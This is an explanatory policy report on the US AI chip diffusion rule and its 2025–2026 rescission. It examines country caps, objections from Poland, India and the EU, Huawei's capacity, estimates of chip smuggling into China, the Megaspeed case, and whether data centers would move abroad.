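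Patel and colleagues estimated that for the next few years all the major American cloud companies would keep well over half of their computing power in the United States and more than three quarters in the top tier. The 50 and 25 percent limits would therefore have changed little. The 7 percent limit mattered more, since Microsoft's plans for Malaysia would have brought it close to that limit. Oracle, which had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, was well over the limits. It campaigned publicly against the rule. Its *America Last Relegating US National Security to Leading from Behind* (2025) attacked both the country list and the new class of "trusted" exporters, a status Oracle would have had to apply for, as would Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

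The Gulf states could also have gained in some ways. CSIS thought the UAE was well placed to obtain national status for its companies, which would have given them predictable limits instead of a separate decision on every shipment. Both CSIS and Patel and colleagues expected Gulf buyers to benefit from the small-order exception, but the provision blocking most license exceptions in D:1 and D:4 countries seemed to rule this out.

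### Where the system could fail

The small-order exception relied on buyers to report honestly who owned them and what they had bought. A smuggler could set up 59 seemingly unrelated companies and have each buy 1,699 H100s. That would supply the 100,000-chip data center in a single year, without a license and without using any of the country's allocation. Shipments of fewer than about 200 H100s did not require advance notice. Patel and colleagues expected smugglers to exploit the exception, since Huawei had already used a network of shell companies to obtain chips and manufacturing equipment. They acknowledged that it would at least leave more of a paper trail.

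BIS would also have had trouble counting chips that arrived in early 2025. It told the public that it would count exports toward the allocations from January 1, 2025, but under the regulatory text it would count only the chips it had licensed. The two methods would give similar results in the UAE, where H100s already needed a license. But companies could normally import H100s into India or Malaysia without a license until May 15, so BIS would have no licenses to count. Patel and colleagues wondered how companies would report these shipments, since they did not yet have to comply. A company that expected to get validated status might also keep buying while it waited, then learn after a rejection that it had used up its own annual limit or much of the country's allocation.

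Even an accurate count would not have ensured a sensible distribution, because BIS reserved no share of a country's allocation for hospitals, universities or local companies. Heim noted that if Amazon's cloud division was the first to get licenses in a country, less would remain for everyone else. One company could use up the whole allocation with a cluster of about 13,000 GB300s, which Patel and colleagues describe as an investment on the order of $1 billion. Companies therefore had a reason to apply early, even for chips they did not yet need. CSIS expected governments to respond by deciding which projects should get the chips, although BIS had given them no formal role in choosing among applicants.

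Under the rule, BIS would have had a heavy workload processing licenses, tracking purchases by thousands of possible buyers and checking data centers around the world. Goodrich described its enforcement capacity as "quite limited". The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) supported the rule's security goals but urged the government to match any revised version to what it could implement and enforce.

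## Objections from India, Poland and other countries in the middle tier

The European Commission objected to the diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, the day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released it. Poland protested two days later, while India and Switzerland responded more quietly. Governments and their advisers complained that the tiers slighted allies, divided the EU's single market, made investments hard to plan, and would leave their countries dependent on American cloud companies. They had less reason to complain about the number of chips allowed, at least in 2025. Poland had about a tenth as many advanced chips as BIS would have licensed for it by 2027. India's public AI program was closer to the limit, and one private project planned there would have far exceeded it.

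### Poland's complaint about its rank

Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's deputy prime minister and digital affairs minister, called the decision "incomprehensible" and said the US administration "does not understand that it has a loyal ally", according to the Polish Press Agency's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). His ministry said nobody had consulted it. The White House had said the rule followed ten months of engagement with groups including foreign allies and partners. Both statements could be true if US officials had spoken to other governments or to other Polish ministries.

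Gawkowski asked the foreign ministry for urgent action and said he would appeal to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology. The Polish embassy in Washington asked why Poland was in the middle tier. A deputy foreign minister discussed the matter with the US ambassador, and the United States promised consultations. In February, Gawkowski's deputy Dariusz Standerski told a parliamentary committee that the decision could harm economic relations with the United States and affect investment elsewhere in Central and Eastern Europe, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025). Gawkowski also raised the limits with Vice President JD Vance at the AI summit in Paris that month. Soon afterwards, Standerski said he saw "a big chance" that Poland would move to the top tier, according to a news report reposted on the website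 Froggyweb.

Poland could point to NATO estimates that it spent about 4.1 percent of its GDP on defense in 2024, more than any other member. Estonia, Latvia, Greece and Lithuania had the next highest shares in Europe, and BIS put all four in the middle tier. Spain, Belgium and Canada were in the top tier, although each spent less than 1.4 percent. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) also complained that the United States was treating NATO allies unequally.

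But BIS's stated criteria did not include military spending, and a large defense budget doesn't stop a reseller from sending chips on to China. Poland had a better argument when Standerski said the outgoing administration had been unable to give a specific reason. Leopoldo Rubinacci, a senior trade official at the European Commission, told members of the European Parliament on February 19 that Washington had "simply not given us an explanation", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission's strategy for responding to Donald Trump's trade threats*.

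Switzerland, which belongs to neither NATO nor the EU, was also placed in the middle tier. Economics Minister Guy Parmelin criticized the classification as not transparent, according to Digitec's *Fewer AI chips for Switzerland*. Switzerland later hired Akin Gump, one of Washington's largest lobbying firms, Swissinfo reports.

The rule offered larger allocations and validated status, but neither would have moved Poland to the top tier. In May 2025, after the Commerce Department announced that it would drop the rule, Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski called the dispute "a storm in a teacup" and said Poland's quota had been five times what it needed, according to PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*. He said the government had instead been annoyed that there were "categories and groups" at all.

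### The divided single market

BIS put 17 of the 27 EU members in the middle tier: all 13 that had joined since 2004, including Poland and the Baltic states, plus Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. The other ten were in the top tier. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* described the EU as "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Virkkunen and Šefčovič, the commissioners for technology and trade, wanted EU buyers to have access to American chips without limits.

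Members of the European Parliament said in a formal question to the Commission that the tiers threatened the functioning of the single market and the EU's common approach to AI, according to *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), the Parliament's briefing for a debate on February 11. The sale of a server from Munich to a customer in Vienna, for example, would have been a reexport to the middle tier. Euronews (2025) asked how importers were supposed to handle such transfers and quoted the analyst Antonia Hmaidi, who called the choice of countries "baffling".

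The exception for small orders would have helped the customer in Vienna only in some cases, though the White House could reply that most orders were small enough to need no license. The exception covered reexports, but the exporter had to ship directly to the company that would own the chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security excluded sales through distributors. A university that bought two servers from a local dealer might therefore have been unable to use it.

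The 17 EU countries in the middle tier had generous allocations, totaling 13.43 billion TPP, or about 848,000 H100s. But BIS tied each allocation to one country, so Poland could not use what Malta left over. Each government also had to negotiate separately with Washington if it wanted its allocation doubled. Those talks would have covered export controls, among other subjects. An EU regulation partly governs export controls, and a member state can add some national controls but cannot change the regulation.

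The headquarters test could have affected chips even in top-tier countries. EuroHPC, the EU body that buys supercomputers jointly with member states, has its seat in Luxembourg, which was in the middle tier. On a literal reading, chips it owned in Germany would not have qualified for the top-tier exemption. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reports fears among EU authorities and researchers that the controls could derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers.

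The Commission tried to negotiate, but Rubinacci told the Parliament in February that talks were on hold while US officials waited for decisions on AI policy. The concern about the single market continued after the rule ended. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *EU splits on US-led initiative as new export control regime* that EU governments disagreed over whether to join Pax Silica, a US-led initiative, partly because they feared that new chip controls could divide the market again.

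### Would Poland have reached its cap?

Poland had about 5,000 advanced GPUs in January 2025, mainly in universities and research centers, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs' *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025). That is about 10 percent of the 49,898 H100s that fit within the country allocation. Standerski put the share below 10 percent in Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025).

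These comparisons make Poland look closer to the cap than it was, because BIS would not have counted chips that arrived before 2025. Poland could have kept its 5,000 chips and licensed 49,898 more, an elevenfold increase in three years. If all 5,000 were H100s, Poland could have doubled its stock every year through the end of 2027, adding 35,000, and stayed within its allocation. Tripling the stock every year would have used up the allocation early in 2027. Universities could also have each bought up to 1,699 H100s a year under the small-order exception, and these would not have counted toward the cap.

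The government's spending plans were also too small to use up the allocation. In November 2024 it announced 1 billion zloty (€235 million) for AI, and Gawkowski later promised 4.5 billion zloty for an AI fund. At about $30,000 per chip, the two sums together would have bought roughly 44,000 H100s, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. Much of the fund was EU money that Poland was going to spend anyway, and not only on AI.

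A single very large data center would have exceeded Poland's allocation. In February 2025 the European Commission announced plans for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips each. One in Poland using Nvidia's B200s would have needed 3.6 billion TPP, more than four times the country allocation and more than twice the doubled allocation. The operator would have needed national validated status and could not have installed all the chips until the last quarter of 2026.

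So Standerski was largely right when he said that the limit would not halt AI development in Poland in 2025 or 2026 but was a problem in the long term.

### Would India have reached its cap?

Officials in New Delhi said on January 16 that the government was evaluating the effects of the diffusion rule, according to Republic World's *Government Evaluates Impact of US AI Chip Restrictions on India's AI Vision* (2025). A month later, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Donald Trump agreed to work on a roadmap for building American AI infrastructure in India. In *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, Bean calls this commitment "totally incongruent" with the rule.

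On April 10, the think tank Carnegie India brought together Indian and US officials, companies and experts. Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025), in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*, report that participants generally agreed the rule should be revised, although its security rationale remained sound. An executive from a US-based chip company expected India to exceed its cap soon, since it would cover only about 17,000 next-generation chips.

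The best figures for testing this come from the IndiaAI Mission, a government program with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion). Private companies rent chips to startups, universities and public agencies through the program, and the government pays up to 40 percent of the cost. The original target was 10,000 GPUs, but in January 2025 ten companies qualified with offers of more than 18,000 (Ministry of Electronics & IT, *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives*, 2025). IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw put the total at 18,693, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s (CIOTechOutlook, *India Advances AI Mission with Indigenous Models and Enhanced GPU Power*, 2025). The total rose to 34,333 in May 2025 (Ministry of Electronics & IT, *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs*, 2025) and had passed 38,000 by October 2026, according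 to the government website Digital India.

The table compares the Polish and Indian figures with the country allocation, treating every chip as an H100.

| | Chips | Share of country allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, stock in January 2025 | 5,000 | 10% |
| Poland, need implied by Sikorski | 10,000 | 20% |
| IndiaAI, original target | 10,000 | 20% |
| IndiaAI, January 2025 | 18,693 | 37% |
| IndiaAI, May 2025 | 34,333 | 69% |
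| IndiaAI, October 2026 | 38,000 | 76% |

The Indian percentages are rough because the program mixes weaker chips, such as Nvidia's L4, with stronger ones. The H100s and H200s alone, which were offered in January, account for 29 percent of the allocation. The price list from May includes B200s but not their quantities. If all 15,916 chips added that month had been B200s, the program would have reached about 865 million TPP, 9 percent above the allocation. The executive's warning was therefore plausible for a country that was about to buy newer chips.

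But the companies had only offered these chips to the program. Some were probably already in India, and others could arrive without a license before the May deadline. The fourteen companies that made offers in the two rounds could also have used the small-order exception. If each had a separate parent company and bought its full 1,699 H100s directly from exporters, they could have imported about 23,800 a year without using any of India's allocation. Over three years, that would exceed the allocation. I would therefore not expect IndiaAI alone to have exhausted India's cap by late 2026, though other Indian buyers competing for the same licenses might have done so in 2026 or 2027.

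Private projects were much larger. Reliance, one of India's largest companies, planned a 1-gigawatt AI data center with Nvidia in Jamnagar. Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission* lists it among the projects that might suffer. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. If a third of the electricity went to cooling and other equipment, the site could run about 520,000 H100s, more than ten times the country allocation. Even with national validated status, Reliance could have installed only about 320,000 by 2027, enough to fill three fifths of the site. It would have reached the cap sooner with newer chips.

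Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, argue that India did not face a fixed national limit, mainly because Indian companies could apply for national status. But they doubt that any Indian company would get this status without an agreement between the Indian and US governments.

Participants at the Carnegie meeting also wanted caps that reflected a country's population, its use of AI and its friendliness to the United States. The uniform allocation came to about 34 H100s per million people in India, 1,300 in Poland and 36,000 in Estonia. A uniform limit makes some sense for training, since a cluster of 50,000 chips can produce the same model in Estonia as in India, but much less sense for running finished models, because the number of chips needed grows with the number of users.

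### Planning beyond 2027

BIS presented its figures for 2025 through 2027 as a roadmap that would give companies predictability. It also promised a public dashboard showing how much of each country's allocation it had licensed. Gulf companies, which already needed licenses, might have welcomed this. Indian and Polish companies had been able to buy chips without a license, so for them the roadmap created new uncertainty about what would happen after 2027.

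India's program ran past that date. The government approved the IndiaAI providers for 36 months, with a possible 12-month extension, so their offers could remain open until 2028 or 2029. Hmaidi made a similar point about Portugal, which would not be buying large data centers soon but might want them in five years. A country with little demand in 2025 could not know whether its allocation would grow with its needs.

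Companies would also have had to choose between more chips and better ones. Sahu and Rao argue that tracking different chip types under a TPP limit would require coordination between industry and government, and regulatory capacity that India lacked. Validated companies had higher limits and their own schedule, but they still had no figures for 2028.

Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, wrote that middle-tier countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence". Poland's allocation of 49,898 H100s was not trivial. Running in one cluster at theoretical peak speed, the chips could have performed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold for the control on model weights, in a little over three weeks. But Sankowski had understood the purpose of the limits. BIS wrote that the country allocation would let buyers develop models "short of the frontier",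 and it set the ceilings for national validated end users about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. Doubling the allocation or granting a company validated status would have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

### Dependence on American cloud companies

Polish and Indian analysts expected the rule to make their countries more reliant on American technology. PISM warned that middle-tier countries might have to import the most advanced models. Sahu and Rao thought that even Indian companies that owned validated data centers would become tied to American hardware and software.

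The chip limits partly support this argument. An American company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Poland, which is more than the country allocation for all buyers without validated status. A Polish company could have owned more than 70,000 by 2027, but only if the US government granted it national validated status.

BIS had already said that people everywhere could keep using even the most advanced models through applications and programming interfaces, which it placed under no new restrictions. This addresses the worry that Poles or Indians would lose access to AI, but it does little for a government that wants local companies to own the hardware, since these services would often run on American companies' chips.

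India's objections also conflicted with each other. Sahu and Rao worried about dependence, while participants at the Carnegie meeting complained that the 7 percent limit could hold back American cloud companies' investments in India. Removing that limit would have brought more chips into the country, but American companies would have controlled more of them.

Some of this dependence existed without the rule. IndiaAI was meant to build up Indian computing power, but its price lists include Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia2 chips under the names of Amazon's own cloud packages. This suggests that Indian providers were reselling Amazon's service.

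## Whether the caps would have served their purpose

Companies and analysts disagreed about whether the caps would push buyers toward Chinese suppliers or reduce smuggling, and whether the largest data centers would move abroad without them. BIS never applied the caps, so nobody could observe how a capped country behaved. But later data on chip production, smuggling and imports help check some of the assumptions behind these predictions.

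### Would capped buyers have turned to Huawei?

Nvidia attacked the rule on the day BIS released it, arguing that it would weaken American competitiveness without reducing any threat. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that customers in the middle tier would look to China if they could not count on American supply. He asked the Trump administration to remove the numerical limits but keep the security standards for data centers. Oracle's executive vice president, Ken Glueck, went furthest, writing that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 percent and hand it to the Chinese.

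Oracle's number doesn't match the market at the time. According to Epoch AI's page *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The other 18 percent includes the 18 partners without caps, so the middle tier's share of the total outside China was less than 18 ÷ 90, or 20 percent. Glueck may have had future sales in mind, but the middle tier would have had to grow enormously to justify the claim.

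A buyer can also switch only if a Chinese seller has chips to spare. In 2025, Huawei was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that he expected Huawei to make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and to deliver most or all of them within China.

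The gap is still very large. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei would therefore need about 100,000 Ascend 950s to match one country's allocation under the diffusion rule, which is half the number of AI chips Kessler thought it could make in all of 2025.

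Demand inside China makes large exports even less likely. Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion of Nvidia's weakened H20 chips between the chips' introduction in 2024 and the American restrictions of April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Smuggled Nvidia chips could sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Companies would be unlikely to pay that much if Huawei could meet their needs.

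In the best-known attempt to sell Huawei's chips abroad, a Malaysian deputy minister announced in May 2025 that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026. The government withdrew the statement within days, and Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia. A deployment of that size would not have replaced American chips in any country with large plans for AI, though even a few thousand chips could give Huawei a foothold, and the Chinese government might accept shortages at home to win customers abroad.

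Smith's warning was also about trust, which production figures don't measure. A government that expected to hit its cap in 2028 might have started working with Huawei in 2025, long before Huawei could deliver many chips. No country faced a cap, so there is no record of how many would have done this. But Huawei's expected supply weakens the warning. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. It identifies high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor, as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028, when fixed caps would have been most restrictive.

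*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the United States should keep its controls on China because Huawei is weak. That weakness also makes it hard to argue that caps on Poland or India would have given Huawei those markets within a few years. Capped buyers would more likely have gone without some of the chips they wanted, or rented computing power from an American cloud company.

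### How many chips were smuggled into China?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the diffusion rule in an April 2025 submission to the Commerce Department and cited smuggling as a reason to tighten it. Nvidia, which opposed the rule, dismissed accounts of chips hidden in fake baby bumps or packed with live lobsters as tall tales. Both companies had commercial interests at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that want them.

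CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, these chips made up 10 percent of the training compute China acquired that year. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS estimate through 2025, and Epoch made its own estimate in April 2026. The table gives all three in H100 equivalents, using Epoch's conversions, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses.

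| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | CNAS estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch's median estimate for the two years is about 13 times the country allocation and would be roughly a third of all AI computing power in China.

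Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first estimate started from chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing or been diverted, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch reduced this total to account for false allegations and for chips that might never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of vendors in the Chinese gray market by the number of chips each sold. It assumed 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and generally 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who didn't use middlemen, which brought the median to 700,000. The final figure is a blend of the two estimates that gives more weight to the first.

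The detection rate matters most, but it is unknown. Epoch assumed a median of 25 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed much of its market model from CNAS, so the rough agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

Customs data offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smugglers would have had more reason to hide the servers from Malaysian customs than from Chinese customs, because selling chips under US export controls is legal in China. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but a sixfold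 difference is hard to explain that way.

Epoch's median estimate of smuggling for 2025 is three times its median for 2024, but smuggling may not have grown because the government dropped the caps. In April 2025, the United States restricted the H20, which Chinese companies had been buying legally. This gave them a new reason to look for smuggled chips. Nvidia's supply of more powerful chips also grew.

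### The Megaspeed case

Two cases account for about 250,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100 equivalents of computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server manufacturer Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed servers on to China. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business.

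Megaspeed, which took its present name in 2023, became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). By November 2025, it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates, containing at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia found servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 had the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, because most seem to have been newer B200s. Its model includes the possibility that none of them went to China.

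The US Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

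BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, seventeen months after the inspection. They now need a license for everything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. The seven include Megaspeed's parent company, Swiftdata, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Liang reports that Apex had a financial arrangement with one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries.

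Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that diversion had occurred. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted controlled chips. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls and has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that Nvidia has previously said it found no evidence of diversion.

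Singapore's investigation was also still open in late November. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said officials had investigated Alice Huang and released her because there was no basis for further prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). As of December 1, no US charges against Megaspeed were public, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

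### Would the caps have stopped such a buyer?

The diffusion rule would have made it much harder for Megaspeed to buy GPUs openly. Even if all 136,000 GPUs had been H100s, they would have filled the allocations of almost three countries. To avoid those allocations, Megaspeed would have had to become a validated end user, disclose its ownership and customers, and admit inspectors. Even a validated company could not have owned 136,000 H100s in one country until the second quarter of 2026.

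But most of this protection comes from the license requirement and the vetting. BIS could have required a license for Malaysia, as it did in November 2026, without limiting how many chips honest buyers there could import. A cap adds protection when vetting fails, because a dishonest company approved by mistake could divert at most the quantity BIS had licensed. But the cap also prevents honest companies from importing more chips, even though those chips pose no risk of diversion.

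The caps would have been less effective against a buyer that hid its size. Megaspeed was a single large customer known to Nvidia, but a smuggler could have split its orders among shell companies so that each fell under the small-order exception.

Anthropic asked the government to close this gap by lowering the threshold below which orders needed no license. This would have meant more paperwork for universities and small companies, which the exception was supposed to spare. Anthropic also wanted middle-tier countries with strong data center security to be able to obtain more chips through agreements with the United States. That would have gone further than the rule's own arrangements, under which a government could at most double its allocation. Its other request was more money for enforcement. Anthropic and Microsoft both wanted security standards for data centers abroad, but they disagreed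 about whether the United States should also limit the number of chips.

The cases since 2025 support Anthropic's view that smuggling was a serious problem, though most of the computing power involved seems to have been in whole servers that companies ordered through ordinary sales channels. The Departments of Commerce and Justice say that seventeen people in six investigations have faced smuggling charges under the Trump administration. Prosecutors could therefore pursue smugglers without the caps, but the charges don't show how much smuggling the caps would have prevented.

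### Renting chips instead of importing them

A Chinese company can use a chip without owning it or bringing it to China. It can rent a server in Malaysia, send its data and software over the internet, and copy the trained model back to China. Export controls traditionally apply when goods, software or technology move from one party or country to another. In a rental, the server stays in place and the data center still owns it. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that US controls generally permitted such rentals, subject to restrictions on certain uses and customers. Epoch AI excludes these rentals from its smuggling estimates.

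The amounts can be large. If a Chinese developer rented 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, the chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for controlled models, in about 117 days at their theoretical peak speed:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (10,000 × 989.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 10.1 million seconds

For this reason, the 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites matter, as do the 50,000 it did not find. If Chinese customers rented the GPUs that Nvidia found, they gained the computing power without smuggling, and an inspector counting servers could not have detected it.

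The diffusion rule addressed part of this gap by restricting how validated end users and top-tier buyers could rent out chips for training the most advanced models. It left smaller training runs and the use of finished models largely unrestricted. The caps would have reduced the number of chips available for rent in Malaysia, but this would have affected Malaysian customers too.

BIS dealt with the problem more directly in November 2026, when it announced a control on remote access that does not depend on how many chips a country has. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centers must now check whether anyone in an arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

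### Would the largest data centers have moved abroad?

The case for limiting even trustworthy buyers rested on where data centers would be built. In *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, a study for RAND, Pilz, Mahmood and Heim (2025) estimated that AI data centers worldwide could need 68 gigawatts of power by 2027. If American companies could not get enough electricity at home, they might build abroad, which the researchers warned could weaken the US lead in computing power and make the companies' technology easier to steal. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading system alone would need 9 gigawatts in 2030 if growth continued.

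*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have limited time to pull ahead. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may become more interested in data centers as a way to hurt their rivals. The war in Iran made this concern more immediate for the Gulf. In April 2026, Epoch AI wrote that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

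These are reasons to care where data centers are, but they don't all support the diffusion rule's country tiers. A coalition of democracies would presumably include Poland, Portugal and India, which BIS put in the same tier as the Gulf monarchies. The risk of attack depends more on a site's neighbors than on the host government's record on export controls.

So far, the feared move abroad has not happened on a large scale. The United States took 78 percent of new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, up from an average of 72 percent since 2022, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data. China had about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because it relied more on weaker chips. The largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2, is in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center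 in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

Epoch's national shares come mostly from customs records, which work well because Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips. But they can miss chips that smugglers later move elsewhere. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's separate data on individual clusters and treats the Chinese figures in that data as lower bounds because so little information is public. Still, China's true share would have to be several times higher than estimated to threaten the American lead.

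The figures also fit Patel and colleagues' view that the 50 and 25 percent limits on large American companies would have changed little. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All countries other than the United States and China, including the top-tier partners, together had only 18 percent of the world total. Individual companies could still have exceeded their limits, as Oracle expected to.

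The period between May 2025 and November 2026 is the closest thing to a test of the caps, because companies could send H100s to India, Brazil or Malaysia in any quantity and the American share still rose. But the period was short. Data centers take years to plan and build, and developers chose many of the sites that received chips in early 2026 while they still expected the caps to apply. The Gulf states, which had the money and energy for the largest projects, needed licenses throughout. If electricity in the United States becomes scarcer later in the decade, companies may have stronger reasons to build abroad than they had in 2025 and 2026.

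## How the rule was dropped, from May 2025 to November 2026

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to start complying with it. The announcement was only a press release, so it did not change the text of the regulations. BIS did not publish a repeal until November 19, 2026. For the eighteen months in between, the rule remained in the regulations, but the government had promised not to enforce it.

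### The announcement of May 2025

BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Poland had made much the same complaint. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries". BIS said it would publish a formal repeal and later a replacement, but gave no date for either. *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that the announcement came in the week of President Trump's trip to the Middle East, where several American companies were seeking AI investments.

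BIS issued three guidance documents the same day. They did not change the regulations, but WilmerHale warns that they could still create obligations. Some license requirements apply only if an exporter has "knowledge" of a prohibited use, and that knowledge is harder to deny once BIS has published the warning signs.

One document concerned the training of AI models for companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. An exporter could need a license to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if the exporter knew that a model trained on them for such a company would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Americans who supported such training in other ways, such as through a service contract, could also need a license. The document did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad for ordinary commercial models.

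Another document listed signs that a customer might divert chips, such as a buyer giving only a residential address for a large order, or a cloud provider being unable to confirm that its own customers were outside China. BIS also advised exporters to check whether data centers had the infrastructure to run servers drawing more than 10 megawatts. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts would power about 980 such servers, containing about 7,800 chips.

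The third document dealt with Huawei's Ascend chips. Under General Prohibition 10, nobody may buy, use, finance or service an item they know is connected to an export violation. BIS thought Huawei had probably obtained its chips in violation of US controls, so a company could break American law by using them, even outside China. BIS exempted only testing a chip to find out what it could do. Microsoft had warned that capped buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. The administration removed the caps and, on the same day, made it legally risky to buy from the main Chinese supplier.

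### What it means to leave a rule unenforced

When the diffusion rule took effect in January 2025, BIS reworded parts of the earlier regulations on AI chips, and only another published rule could restore the old wording. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) wrote after the announcement that the earlier rules remained in effect, but the wording of some had changed.

Suppose a company wanted to ship a server with eight H100s to Warsaw in June 2025. Under the regulations, it still needed a license or had to meet the conditions of an exception, but BIS had said in the press release that it would not pursue companies that did neither. The company therefore had to decide how much to rely on a promise that the government could withdraw.

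Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce Department official, was not willing to rely on it. She told a BIS advisory committee meeting that month that her advice would be "to comply with the rules as they are published", according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is ‘Incredibly Unclear,’ Industry Officials Say* (2025). BIS officials had spoken of raising penalties and considered allowing more time to bring cases over past violations, so a shipment that seemed safe in 2025 might lead to a case years later.

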